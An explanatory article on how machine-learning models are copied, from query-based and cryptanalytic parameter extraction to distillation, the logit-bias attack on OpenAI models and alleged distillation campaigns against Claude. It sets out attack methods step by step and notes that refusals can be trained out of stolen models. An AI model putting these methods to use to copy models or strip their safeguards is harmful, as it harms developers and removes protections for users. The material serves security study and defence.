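# Model extraction and model theft: how AI models are copied, how they are protected on user devices, and what EU law requires

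## What does it mean to copy or steal a model?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training produces a long list of numbers, and anyone who has those numbers and a description of how to combine them can run the model. Model theft means acquiring a model without authorisation, either by taking the file that holds the numbers or by rebuilding the model from its outputs.

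*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), credits Tramèr and colleagues with the first demonstrations of rebuilding a model. They copied several kinds of model, including neural networks, from commercial online services. Developers have since put more and more models on phones, cars and sensors, where the customer has the model file itself.

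### What a model consists of

Suppose a company sells a skin-lesion classifier, a model that labels a photograph of a mole as benign or malignant. Hospitals use it as an online service. Their software sends photographs to the company's servers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request results from another. Consumers install a phone app that contains the model and runs it entirely on the phone. Running a trained model on a new input is called inference.

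*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons to offer an app like the company's: faster responses, lower network use and, for health data in particular, rules that limit what may leave the device. The paper also notes that developers train such a model elsewhere and then compress it to fit a small device, so the app may hold a reduced version of the model that runs on the servers.

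The classifier is a neural network, which is a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights A, adds further numbers B, and applies a fixed function g to the result:

f(a) = g(A·a + B)

The architecture is how many layers the model has, how wide they are, and which function g each one uses. The parameters are the entries of A and B, and their values are set during training. A model can have millions of parameters. One image classifier that Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) set out to copy in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* had 193 million.

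The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If a photograph yields logits of 1.2 for benign and 3.4 for malignant, softmax gives about 10% and 90%. Logits of 11.2 and 13.4 would give the same percentages, because only the difference between them matters. Probabilities therefore give a customer slightly less information than logits, and the word "malignant" alone gives far less than either. Jagielski and colleagues rank API outputs by how much they reveal, from the bare label to the full set of logits, and expect attackers to do better when the API reveals more.

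Someone who can only send inputs and see outputs has query access, also called black-box access. Full access, or white-box access, means being able to read the parameters and the architecture. Many real situations fall in between. For example, organisations often train a publicly known architecture on their own private data, according to *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit MITRE still updates. An outsider can then guess the architecture, so most of what remains secret is the parameters.

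### Four routes to a copy

To copy the classifier through the API, an attacker needs an account, photographs and a computer to train on. In the usual procedure, described in MITRE D3FEND's *Extract AI Model* (which reproduces an ATLAS entry), the attacker sends many inputs, records the outputs and uses them as labels to train a separate model. The photographs do not need diagnoses attached, because the company's model supplies them. The attacker does not have to break in either. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Model Inference API Access* covers attackers with legitimate access, which would include a paying hospital. The result is a new model that behaves more or less like the original but has its own parameters and perhaps a different architecture. For small networks under favourable conditions, an attacker can also obtain working parameters directly from queries.

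A thief can get something better from the phone app, because the model's file sits in the phone's storage and its parameters pass through memory during inference. The attacker needs the app, a phone they control, and the skill to get round any encryption or isolation the company has used. They don't need photographs or a training run. They get the company's own parameters and architecture, but only in the version that shipped, which may have been compressed for the phone.

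Attackers can also learn about a model from physical signals. A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary with the numbers it is processing, and such by-products of computation are called side channels. The attacker usually needs either physical access to the device and measuring equipment, or a program of their own running on the same machine. Jagielski and colleagues point to work by Batina and colleagues, who recovered a network's weights by monitoring the microprocessor that ran it. Depending on the attack, side channels can reveal the model's architecture alone or its parameters as well.

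The last route is to take the model from its developer. In the stages MITRE describes, an attacker steals account names and passwords, moves from one machine to the next, searches software repositories, model repositories and cloud storage, and sends what they find over a channel they control. An insider, such as an employee or contractor who already has access, can skip most of these steps. This route could yield the most, because the uncompressed model may be stored with the training photographs, the training code and unreleased versions.

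Model extraction means rebuilding a model from its outputs or from physical signals. Direct copying means taking the model itself from storage or memory, on a phone or on a server. Defences against one do little against the other. For example, a customer can still use the API's answers to a million photographs to try to rebuild a model whose file is encrypted, and a cap on queries does not prevent anyone from copying the file.

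### How close a copy has to be

Unlike direct copying, extraction may not reproduce the original model exactly, so the quality of the copy matters. How to judge that quality depends on what the attacker wants, and Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three aims. O denotes the original model, Ô the copy, x an input and y the true answer.

- Task accuracy: make Ô(x) = y as often as possible on the inputs the model is meant for. The copy should be right about lesions, and whether it agrees with the original is beside the point.
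- Fidelity: make Ô(x) = O(x) as often as possible on some chosen range of inputs. The copy should give the original's label even where that label is wrong.
- Functional equivalence: make Ô(x) = O(x) for every possible x, including photographs of shoes and random noise.

A copy can be as accurate as the original model and still give different answers on many inputs, which lowers its fidelity. Suppose the company's classifier and a copy each label 900 of 1,000 test photographs correctly, but give the same label on only 850. If there are only two possible labels, the models disagree only when one is right and the other is wrong. Because they have the same number of correct answers, each is right on 75 of the 150 photographs where they disagree. Both are therefore right on 825 photographs and wrong on 25.

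| | Copy right | Copy wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original right | 825 | 75 |
| Original wrong | 75 | 25 |

Both models have 90% accuracy, and the copy's fidelity is 85%. Two models with 90% accuracy could agree on as few as 800 of the 1,000 photographs, if they shared no errors, or on all 1,000. The copy is as good as the original for a competitor who wants to sell a lesion app, because it is equally accurate. It is much less useful to an attacker who wants to predict where the company's classifier fails, because it reproduces only 25 of the classifier's 100 errors.

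Better data does not close this gap entirely. Jagielski and colleagues ran the same extraction repeatedly on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and measured how often the resulting models agreed. Agreement was 93.4% on ordinary test pictures, where accuracy was about 90%, but fell to 67.1% on deliberately misleading pictures and 60.2% on random noise. Fixing the random starting values and the order of the training examples raised agreement on ordinary pictures only to 93.7%, and small variations in the graphics processor's arithmetic were enough to account for the remaining disagreement. These percentages come from one small dataset, but the cause is general. Part of a network's behaviour depends on chance events in training, and different chance events occur when a copy is trained on the original's answers.

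Functional equivalence avoids this problem, but it still does not give the attacker the company's exact parameters. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In such a network, one can double every parameter going into a neuron (a single unit of a layer), halve the weights going out of it, and get the same output for every input. Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their weights, also leaves the output unchanged. Queries cannot reveal which of these equivalent sets of parameters the company uses, so Jagielski and colleagues call exact extraction impossible for such networks. Any of the sets works equally well for the attacker.

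Jagielski and colleagues proved that checking from their parameters whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues overstates this result by reporting it as a proof that functionally equivalent extraction is NP-hard, which would mean that no efficient general method is known or likely. Jagielski and colleagues also present a working functionally equivalent extraction attack on two-layer networks.

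### What the owner loses

After a theft, the company still has its classifier but has lost exclusivity, and with it the return on what it spent. Jagielski and colleagues cite hardware costs of $61,000 for one training run of a Google model with 340 million parameters, and add that the search for a good architecture and good training settings often costs more than the final run. Data adds to the cost, and for a lesion classifier the photographs, each with a specialist's diagnosis, may well be the largest expense. Ongoing income is also at risk because, according to MITRE D3FEND's *AI Intellectual Property Theft*, the thief has unlimited use of a service for which the owner charges.

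A copy also helps an attacker who wants the original model to make mistakes. An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets it wrong. For example, a dermatologist would still recognise a melanoma in an altered photograph that the model classifies as benign. With full access to a copy, the attacker can compute which pixels to change, and MITRE D3FEND's *Full AI Model Access* points out that they can do this offline, where the owner has little chance of noticing. Jagielski and colleagues call this motive reconnaissance and contrast it with theft for money. The higher the copy's fidelity, the more of the misleading images that work on it will also work on the original. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that find adversarial examples through query access alone, so keeping the parameters secret makes the search harder but does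 not prevent it.

The third loss is control over safeguards, which matters most for the largest models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) covers distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs, when it is done without the developer's permission. The Forum is an industry body representing companies whose models are targeted, so it has a stake in the matter, but its argument can be judged on its merits. A student model trained on outputs that show skill at chemistry or programming learns those skills, but nothing in that training teaches it the original's refusals if the collected outputs contain none. A stolen model file does contain the refusals its developer trained into it, but Vassilev and colleagues note that anyone who can modify the parameters can remove those refusals with further training.

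A lesion classifier has simpler safeguards, perhaps a check that rejects blurred photographs or a notice telling the user to see a doctor. Stolen copies also don't receive fixes, so if the company corrects a model that misses melanomas on dark skin, the copies will still miss them.

Copying a model is different from recovering its training data. An attacker who is after the data tries to find out whether a certain patient's photograph was in the training set (membership inference), or to reconstruct sensitive features of the data from the model's confidence scores, as in MITRE D3FEND's *Invert AI Model*. These attacks mainly harm the patients. The two kinds of attack help each other, since membership inference works better with a copy that closely reproduces the original's confidence scores.

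### What security catalogues call it

The standard reference works do not agree on terms for copying or stealing a model. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues use "model extraction" and class it under "privacy compromise", alongside attacks on training data, though they acknowledge that ordinary computer security would speak of confidentiality. Their glossary defines extraction as obtaining details of the model's architecture or parameters. MITRE defines it as making a copy that mimics the original's behaviour, and groups it with training-data leaks under *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*. MITRE uses "theft" for the resulting harm, whether the attacker extracted the model or took the file.

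OWASP, a community project on software security, lists the ten main risks for applications built on large language models. An early edition had an entry named Model Theft, which ReversingLabs, a security company, summarised as unauthorised access, copying or exfiltration. The comparison in HackerOne's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025* shows it replaced by Unbounded Consumption, which covers excessive use of a service. Under that heading, SC Media, a trade publication, lists extraction through the API, the training of a "shadow model" and "side-channel attacks", which here means exploiting input filters rather than measuring a chip. Stealing a model file from a server doesn't fit well under Unbounded Consumption. The edition that OWASP (2026) released in August also has no entry called model theft, going by the ten categories in SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

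Researchers also use "extraction" and "theft" inconsistently. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses "extraction" for models on devices, where an attacker can often take the file. Tsiatsikas and colleagues write "theft/extraction", treating the two as one term. Jagielski and colleagues treat theft as a motive for extraction. The EU's AI Act uses the term "model theft" without defining it.

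## Can a model's exact parameters be recovered from its answers?

For a simple model they can, and a few dozen queries are often enough. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the sum into a probability. Suppose the lesion company's first product used only two measurements of a mole, its diameter x₁ and the irregularity of its outline x₂, both scaled so that 0 is average. The probability it gives for a malignant mole is

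p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)))

The attacker wants to find w₁, w₂ and b. Rearranging the model's formula gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, so each answer provides one linear equation in these three unknowns, and the attacker needs three queries to solve for them.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Answer p | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Equation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.119 | −2.0 | b = −2 |
| (1, 0) | 0.269 | −1.0 | w₁ + b = −1 |
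| (0, 1) | 0.182 | −1.5 | w₂ + b = −1.5 |

The parameters are therefore b = −2, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5. For a mole at (3, 2), both the copy and the original give 88.1%. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknown parameters, and each answer gives one equation, so d + 1 answers are enough to find them if no equation can be derived from the others.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied a series of two-class logistic regressions this way, with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per 1,000 queries, a copy would have cost less than ten cents, however much data the owner had trained on. On Amazon's service, they copied one model with 650 queries in 70 seconds and another with 1,485 queries in 149 seconds. On BigML, a smaller service, they copied one decision tree with 1,150 queries and another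 with 4,013, by searching for the input values at which a tree switches branch. In each case, they copied a model they had trained in their own account.

They also attacked a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, running on their own computer instead of a commercial service. A network's equations are not linear, so they fitted the parameters by gradient descent, the trial-and-adjust procedure that developers use for training. After 11,125 queries, the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. But gradient descent can produce parameters that fit the answers without matching the original's, so recovering a network's exact parameters takes a different method.

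### Finding the kinks

That method relies on the ReLU function. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative (off) and otherwise passes its input through unchanged (on). While no unit switches between off and on, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output changes at a constant rate as the input moves along a straight line. When a unit switches, that rate changes abruptly. An input at which this happens is called a critical point. The network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into cells and the output is a linear function of the input within each cell.

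For example, a unit might compute ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1), and the network might multiply its output by 3. The unit contributes nothing when it is off, and when it is on it adds 6 to the output's slope along x₁ and −3 to the slope along x₂. An attacker who measures the slopes just before and just after the critical point therefore sees them change by 6 and −3. Other units don't affect this change, because none of them switches there. The unit's two weights are therefore in the ratio 2 to −1, and the position of the critical point gives the bias, because the unit's input is zero there.

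An attacker cannot tell the scale of the two weights from the jump, but any scale works if they adjust the outgoing factor to match. They also cannot tell the sign, because the unit ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂ + 1), which is on wherever the original is off, produces exactly the same jump. This is more serious, because choosing the wrong sign gives a different network.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, turned this into an attack on whole networks. The attacker moves along lines of inputs looking for critical points, where the slope of the output changes. Each critical point gives one unit's weights up to scale and sign. After working out the signs, the attacker can compute the first layer's outputs and repeat the procedure on the second layer, then the third. The idea comes from cryptanalysis, the study of breaking ciphers. Like a neural network,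 a block cipher alternates linear steps, which contain the secret, with simple public non-linear ones, and cryptanalysts also choose their own inputs. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) still uses the search for critical points, against networks trained to resist the attack.

The largest network in that paper recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard data set. It had 784 inputs, one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of 128 units, and about 100,000 parameters. The attack took about three million (2^21.5) queries and under an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2^−25, or about 0.00000003. Extracting a network with more hidden layers but only 4,020 parameters took about 370,000 queries.

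The attack depends on demanding assumptions. The attacker must know the architecture, be able to submit any numbers as input, and see the raw output, which the network must compute with 64-bit precision. The network must also use ReLU or another function with sharp bends. In most layers after the first, Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs. There are about a million combinations for 20 units, but 2^256 for 256 units, which is too many for any computer to try.

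### Getting past the third layer

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, found a way to determine the signs one unit at a time. Starting from a unit's critical point, they nudge the input in a direction chosen to affect that unit strongly and the others weakly, then in the opposite direction. The unit passes the change through to the output only in the direction that turns it on. Other units make the difference between the two results harder to detect, so they repeat the test at 200 critical points per unit. They tried the method on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units and 1.25 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. They estimate that finding every sign would take about 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

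The experiment on the million-parameter network covered only the signs. It assumed that the attacker had already used the 2020 method to find each unit's weights up to sign. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that the 2020 method fails in practice beyond the third hidden layer. In deeper layers, the equations may not contain enough information to determine all the weights, and the attacker can mistake a kink from a later layer for one in the layer under attack.

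Liu and colleagues fixed both problems well enough to run the attack from start to finish on networks with eight hidden layers of eight units, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They recovered almost all the weights, and the copy's relative error was at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space. The layers are very narrow. By simple arithmetic, only 513 of the CIFAR-10 network's roughly 25,000 parameters come after the first layer. Like earlier attacks, this one assumes a known architecture, raw outputs and 64-bit arithmetic.

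### Working from labels alone

If the API returns only "benign" or "malignant", the attacker cannot measure slopes. They can still find the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the label flips, by narrowing the gap between a benign input and a malignant one. The boundary is flat within each cell and bends only where it crosses into another cell because a unit has switched. These bends are therefore critical points that the attacker can detect from labels.

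Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, published the first attack of this kind on ReLU networks. They report extracting networks with up to 100,000 parameters within hours on one processor core. The parameter count makes this result look stronger than it is. According to Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, those networks had at most four hidden units, so nearly all the parameters must be connections from a large number of inputs. Carlini and colleagues' attack follows the boundary from bend to bend, and its running time grows far more slowly with the number of units. They report extracting a CIFAR-10 network with four hidden layers, 832 hidden units and 935,370 parameters.

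This claim needs the same kind of qualification as the one from 2023. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, report that in the experiments on trained networks, the program that determined the signs had full access to the network and read off the switching units instead of inferring them from labels. A later version of the paper includes a demonstration that uses only labels, but on a network whose weights the researchers had constructed rather than trained.

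Ito and colleagues replaced the sign step with a calculation that reuses the bends already collected and usually needs no further queries. Some weights can't be recovered from the bends, because one unit is never on where the next one switches. For those, they adapted a technique from their earlier paper, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), devised for units that are always on and so have no critical point to find. The result is, to their knowledge, the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks. The target networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units and were trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of test inputs, though these inputs were random noise, not pictures.

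The method needed 2^32.3 queries, or about 5 billion, for the networks with four hidden layers, and 2^36.6, or about 106 billion, for those with six. Computing the weights up to sign then took between 25 seconds and 66 minutes. At the $0.50 per 1,000 queries that Google charged in 2016, copying one of the larger networks, which has roughly 14,000 parameters, would cost about $53 million. The method therefore poses little threat at present to a company that returns only labels. The query count could fall, since nearly all the queries are used to collect bends, and Ito and colleagues name that step as the one to improve.

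Other work relaxes the remaining assumptions one at a time. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) removes the need for the attacker to know the architecture, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) does the same for convolutional networks, the usual design for images. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the sorting of bends by several orders of magnitude and applies label-only extraction to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s.

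The lesion classifier would still be a hard target even if its API returned probabilities, probably because of limited precision. The attacker needs to change the input by tiny amounts and measure tiny changes in the answer, but ordinary photographs store each pixel's brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a service may round its probabilities to the nearest percent. Canales-Martínez and colleagues say their method can work with probabilities in place of logits and can treat a convolutional network as a special case of a fully connected one, so neither feature protects the classifier.

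### The last layer of a language model

Language models are far larger than any of these networks, yet researchers have taken exact parameters from commercial ones, by starting at the output end. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a logit for how likely it is to come next. All the layers but the last turn the prompt into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a table W that has one row per token:

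logits = W · (hidden state)

The width h is typically a few thousand, while the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, so the model computes a long list of logits from a much shorter list of numbers. The attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) exploits this difference.

In a small example, a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two. The rows of W are (1, 0) for token A, (0, 1) for B, (1, 1) for C and (2, −1) for D. The attacker sees only the logits for three prompts, not W or the hidden states.

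| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The third column is twice the first minus the second. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns. Four logits could vary in four independent ways, but these vary in only two, so the table of logits has rank two and the width is two.

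The first two columns also give the attacker a version of the last layer, with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). These rows differ from those of W but have the same relations between them, with C equal to A plus B and D equal to twice A minus B. The attacker has W multiplied by an unknown two-by-two table G. The attacker cannot remove G with queries alone, because a model with last layer W·G and hidden states transformed the opposite way would give identical logits.

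With a real model, rounding errors make every column look slightly independent of the others. Carlini and colleagues use singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation that ranks the independent directions in a table by size, and look for the point where the sizes drop suddenly. They tested this on six open models, whose true widths are known, and came within two of the true width on five. On the smallest, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

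Commercial APIs did not return all the logits. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to keep a word out of the answer. Carlini and colleagues used a large bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside the token that was already most likely. They then subtracted the bias and calculated the difference between each token's logit and that of the most likely token. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave them every logit relative to the same token, which is enough for the attack.

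With OpenAI's permission they tried it on five models that were available in January 2024.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

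OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, had independently found the same weakness. They estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, using less than $1,000 in queries. They also showed that the space in which a model's outputs lie can identify the model and reveal certain kinds of update, which can help customers check whether a provider has quietly changed it.

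### What the providers changed

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. According to the paper, a provider can remove the bias setting, replace it with a list of forbidden tokens, or refuse requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities. OpenAI had already removed a similar combination in 2023 that let customers see log-probabilities for every token of their own prompt.

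An attacker can still recover logits when the log-probabilities are hidden, as long as the bias setting remains. They can raise a token's bias until that token becomes the model's answer, then work out the logit from the bias required. The best version of this attack needs about 3.7 queries per logit, roughly fifteen times the quarter of a query needed with log-probabilities. Removing the bias setting stops these attacks, but also takes it away from customers who use it to control the format of answers. Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings, such as those that control how randomly the model picks its next token, might leak logits too.

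### How much of a current model is exposed

The final layer is a small part of a large model. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open model from Meta, it has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, or about 131 million parameters. That is about 2% of the total, compared with 0.4% in the 65-billion-parameter version. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, although its width roughly indicates the model's overall size.

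They also see no obvious way to reach the layer beneath. The attack works because the last step is linear, which confines the logits to a small flat space, and the layers below it are not linear. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) uses geometry to reach the same conclusion, and attributes the obstacle to the limited information in the outputs, which a cleverer calculation would not change. Nobody had extended the attack past one layer as of June 2026, according to that paper.

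Attacks that work forward from the input, like those on ReLU networks, face other obstacles. A language model's input is a sequence of discrete tokens, so an attacker cannot change it slightly to measure slopes. Carlini and colleagues add that production models use activation functions other than ReLU, contain components such as attention (which lets the model relate tokens to one another) that current attacks cannot handle, return outputs of limited precision, and are orders of magnitude larger than any model extracted so far. Some of these obstacles may be overcome. At the CRYPTO 2026 conference, Asselineau and colleagues presented an attack on networks with what they call non-linear activations. But the trained deep networks that Liu and Ito each extracted completely took real numbers as inputs and had at most tens of thousands of parameters, while a large language model has billions.

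The exact parameters of a current large model look safe from anyone who can only send queries, except possibly those of the last layer where an API still exposes logits. Distillation, which doesn't require the parameters, is probably a larger risk to developers. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether attacks like theirs are a greater threat than distillation.

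## How is a model's behaviour copied without its parameters?

An attacker who only wants the same answers can train a new model on the original's outputs. Researchers call this substitute training, or distillation when they describe a student model learning from a teacher model. Developers routinely distil their own models. Features that protect a large model's exact parameters, such as its size and rounded outputs, hinder this kind of copying much less.

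### Training a substitute

To copy the lesion classifier this way, an attacker might gather 51,000 photographs of moles, send each one to the API and record the classifier's output. They keep 1,000 photographs and the matching outputs for testing, and train a student model on the other 50,000. For each training photograph, a loss function measures how far the student's output is from the classifier's, and gradient descent adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the average loss.

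The loss depends on what the API returns. If it returns a probability p_k for each label k, and the student gives that label the probability q_k, the usual loss is

L = −Σ_k p_k ln q_k

If the API returns only its preferred label y, a single term remains:

L = −ln q_y

Suppose the classifier gives a mole a 60% chance of being malignant and the student currently gives it 80%. The first loss is 0.78 and has its minimum, 0.67, when the student gives 60%, so training moves the student down towards the classifier's answer. The second loss is 0.22 and falls to zero as the student approaches 100%, so training moves the student up, further from the classifier's answer. With labels alone, a doubtful mole and an obvious melanoma can both be marked simply as malignant, so the student has to work out which cases are doubtful from the labels of similar moles. This usually takes more queries.

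The attacker then measures fidelity by comparing the student's labels with the classifier's on the 1,000 reserved photographs. Measuring accuracy requires true diagnoses for those photographs, so an attacker with no medical data can check that the copy agrees with the original but can't tell how often either is right.

A student learns its teacher's behaviour best on inputs like those the teacher was trained on, but the inputs don't have to be realistic. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) queried image classifiers with unrelated pictures, and made a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30. In *Thieves on Sesame Street!*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2020) copied text models built on Google's BERT using random sequences of words, for a few hundred dollars in queries. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Maini and colleagues (2021)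 collected no data, and instead trained a second network to generate images on which student and teacher disagreed. Their copies reached 99% of the original's accuracy on pictures of house numbers after 2 million queries, and 92% on the CIFAR-10 photographs after 20 million. An attacker can therefore copy a model without suitable data, but may need a great many queries.

### From labels to text

When the teacher is a language model, its answer is a sequence of tokens y₁, y₂, … and each token serves as a label. The loss adds up how unlikely the student found each one, given the prompt and the tokens before it:

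L = −Σ_t ln q(y_t | prompt, y₁ … y_{t−1})

An answer of 500 tokens therefore provides 500 labels. The experiments in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) used this form of distillation, which needs only the text that a chat service returns.

Developers who distil their own models have better options because they can train the student on the teacher's probabilities or internal activations, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) describes a variant in which the student writes the text and the teacher's probabilities are used to score each token. This corrects the student's own mistakes, whereas training on the teacher's text only gives it examples of what the teacher would have written. Outsiders seldom have access to the probabilities this method requires.

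*The distillation panic*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, describes developers using a stronger model to write example answers, judge which of two answers is better, and check a student model's work. Using a model to grade answers is also distillation, even if the student never sees a full answer from the stronger model.

### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

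Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and this reasoning trace is better training material for a student model than the answer alone. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also wrongly flags 9% of healthy patients. If asked how likely a patient who tests positive is to be ill, a reasoning model would answer "about 9%". Its trace would work out that, among 1,000 patients, 9 of the 10 who are ill test positive, along with about 89 of the 990 who are healthy, and would then divide 9 by 98. The answer gives the student only a few tokens, which it could memorise, while the trace gives it dozens that spell out a method that works for other numbers.

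According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), traces can also contain information missing from the final answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore show customers a summary instead of the trace. The Frontier Model Forum describes attackers asking a model to explain its reasoning, criticise someone else's or justify a grade, which ordinary customers also do. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewriting traces so that the answers stay correct but a student model learns less from them.

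Hiding the traces may achieve less than it seems to, because a capable attacker would probably follow distillation with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts many problems with checkable answers, and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Javaheri and colleagues compared the two methods using open models on three sets of maths problems. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in all but one case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both.

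They explain this by comparing results over repeated attempts. Distillation did more than reinforcement learning to raise a student's chance of solving a problem at least once in many tries, but reinforcement learning did more to raise its chance on the first try. The distillation loss is large wherever the student gives a low probability to something the teacher wrote, so the student learns to consider a wider range of solutions, including some bad ones. Reinforcement learning then trains the student to produce the good ones more reliably.

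The same paper tested how useful summaries are to an attacker. After reinforcement learning, students trained on traces approximated from summaries improved about as much as students trained on full traces. The researchers also obtained gains using only what the APIs of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 return. They informed the three companies, which approved publication. Because they lacked computing power, they combined training on traces with reinforcement learning only in students of up to 3 billion parameters. The tests also covered only maths, so the result may not hold for larger models or for tasks such as long programming projects.

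In its November study, OpenAI examined a similar question about cybersecurity. It started every run from the same pretrained student and trained it on a teacher's work in programming and defensive security. One version learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces, and the other from what a customer normally sees, which is the final response, a summary of the reasoning and the teacher's use of tools.

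After this first round of training, the student with the exact traces usually did better, the Spanish news site OKDIARIO reports in *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. After further training, it did better only when both students could use the largest amount of computation tested. With less computation, the other student did better. Asianet Newsable's shorter account, *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, mentions that the advantage persisted with more computation but omits the reversal with less.

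OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills, but the result only partly supports this. A well-funded attacker would probably use a large budget, and the exact traces did help at large budgets. But the study compares two distilled students, so it measures what the traces add to the visible outputs, not how much a student gains from distillation overall. OpenAI also ran the study internally and was announcing new protections for its traces. Together with the maths results, the study suggests that hiding traces hinders an attacker less if they can afford reinforcement learning.

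### The alleged campaigns

Adversarial distillation is distillation without the developer's authorisation. It became a public dispute in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI said that it had investigated DeepSeek, among other companies, and that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation. Javaheri and colleagues note that DeepSeek's researchers later rebutted the allegation.

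Anthropic published the first detailed figures on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It alleged that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, which it does not sell in China.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it was after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
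| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1% of the total. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, in some cases with confirmation from other firms. It says it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers, matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

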